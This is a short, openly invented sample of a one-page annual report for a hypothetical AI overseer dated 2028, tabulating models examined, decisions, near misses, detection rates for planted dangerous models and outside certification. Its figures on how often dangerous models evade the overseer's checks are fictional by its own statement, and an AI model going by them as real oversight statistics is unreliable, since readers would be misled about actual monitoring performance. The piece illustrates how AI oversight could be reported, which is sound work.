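All of this would fit on one page. The figures below are invented. They include some that the overseer would rather not publish, because a page without any such figures would give readers reason for suspicion.

| Annual report of the AI overseer | 2028 |
|---|---|
| Models examined | 44, out of 49 that qualified |
| Decisions | 31 passed unchanged, 9 changed, 3 delayed, 1 refused |
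| Dangers found after release in models that had passed | 2, both found by outside researchers |
| Near misses | 6: four with at least two safeguards still working, two with only one |
| Who found the near misses first | Overseer 2, companies 3, outsiders 1 |
| Planted dangerous models caught, familiar kinds | 48 of 48 |
| Planted dangerous models caught, new kinds | 9 of 12 |
| Planted harmless models wrongly flagged | 6 of 60 |
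| New findings sealed | 44, one for each model examined |
| Findings from 2026 due to open | 38: 29 proved right, 7 proved wrong, 2 stayed closed and count as wrong |
| Files from 2026 due for release | 38: 30 released in full, 6 in part, 2 withheld for another year |
| Certified by | An outside checker that chose the planted models and could open every file |
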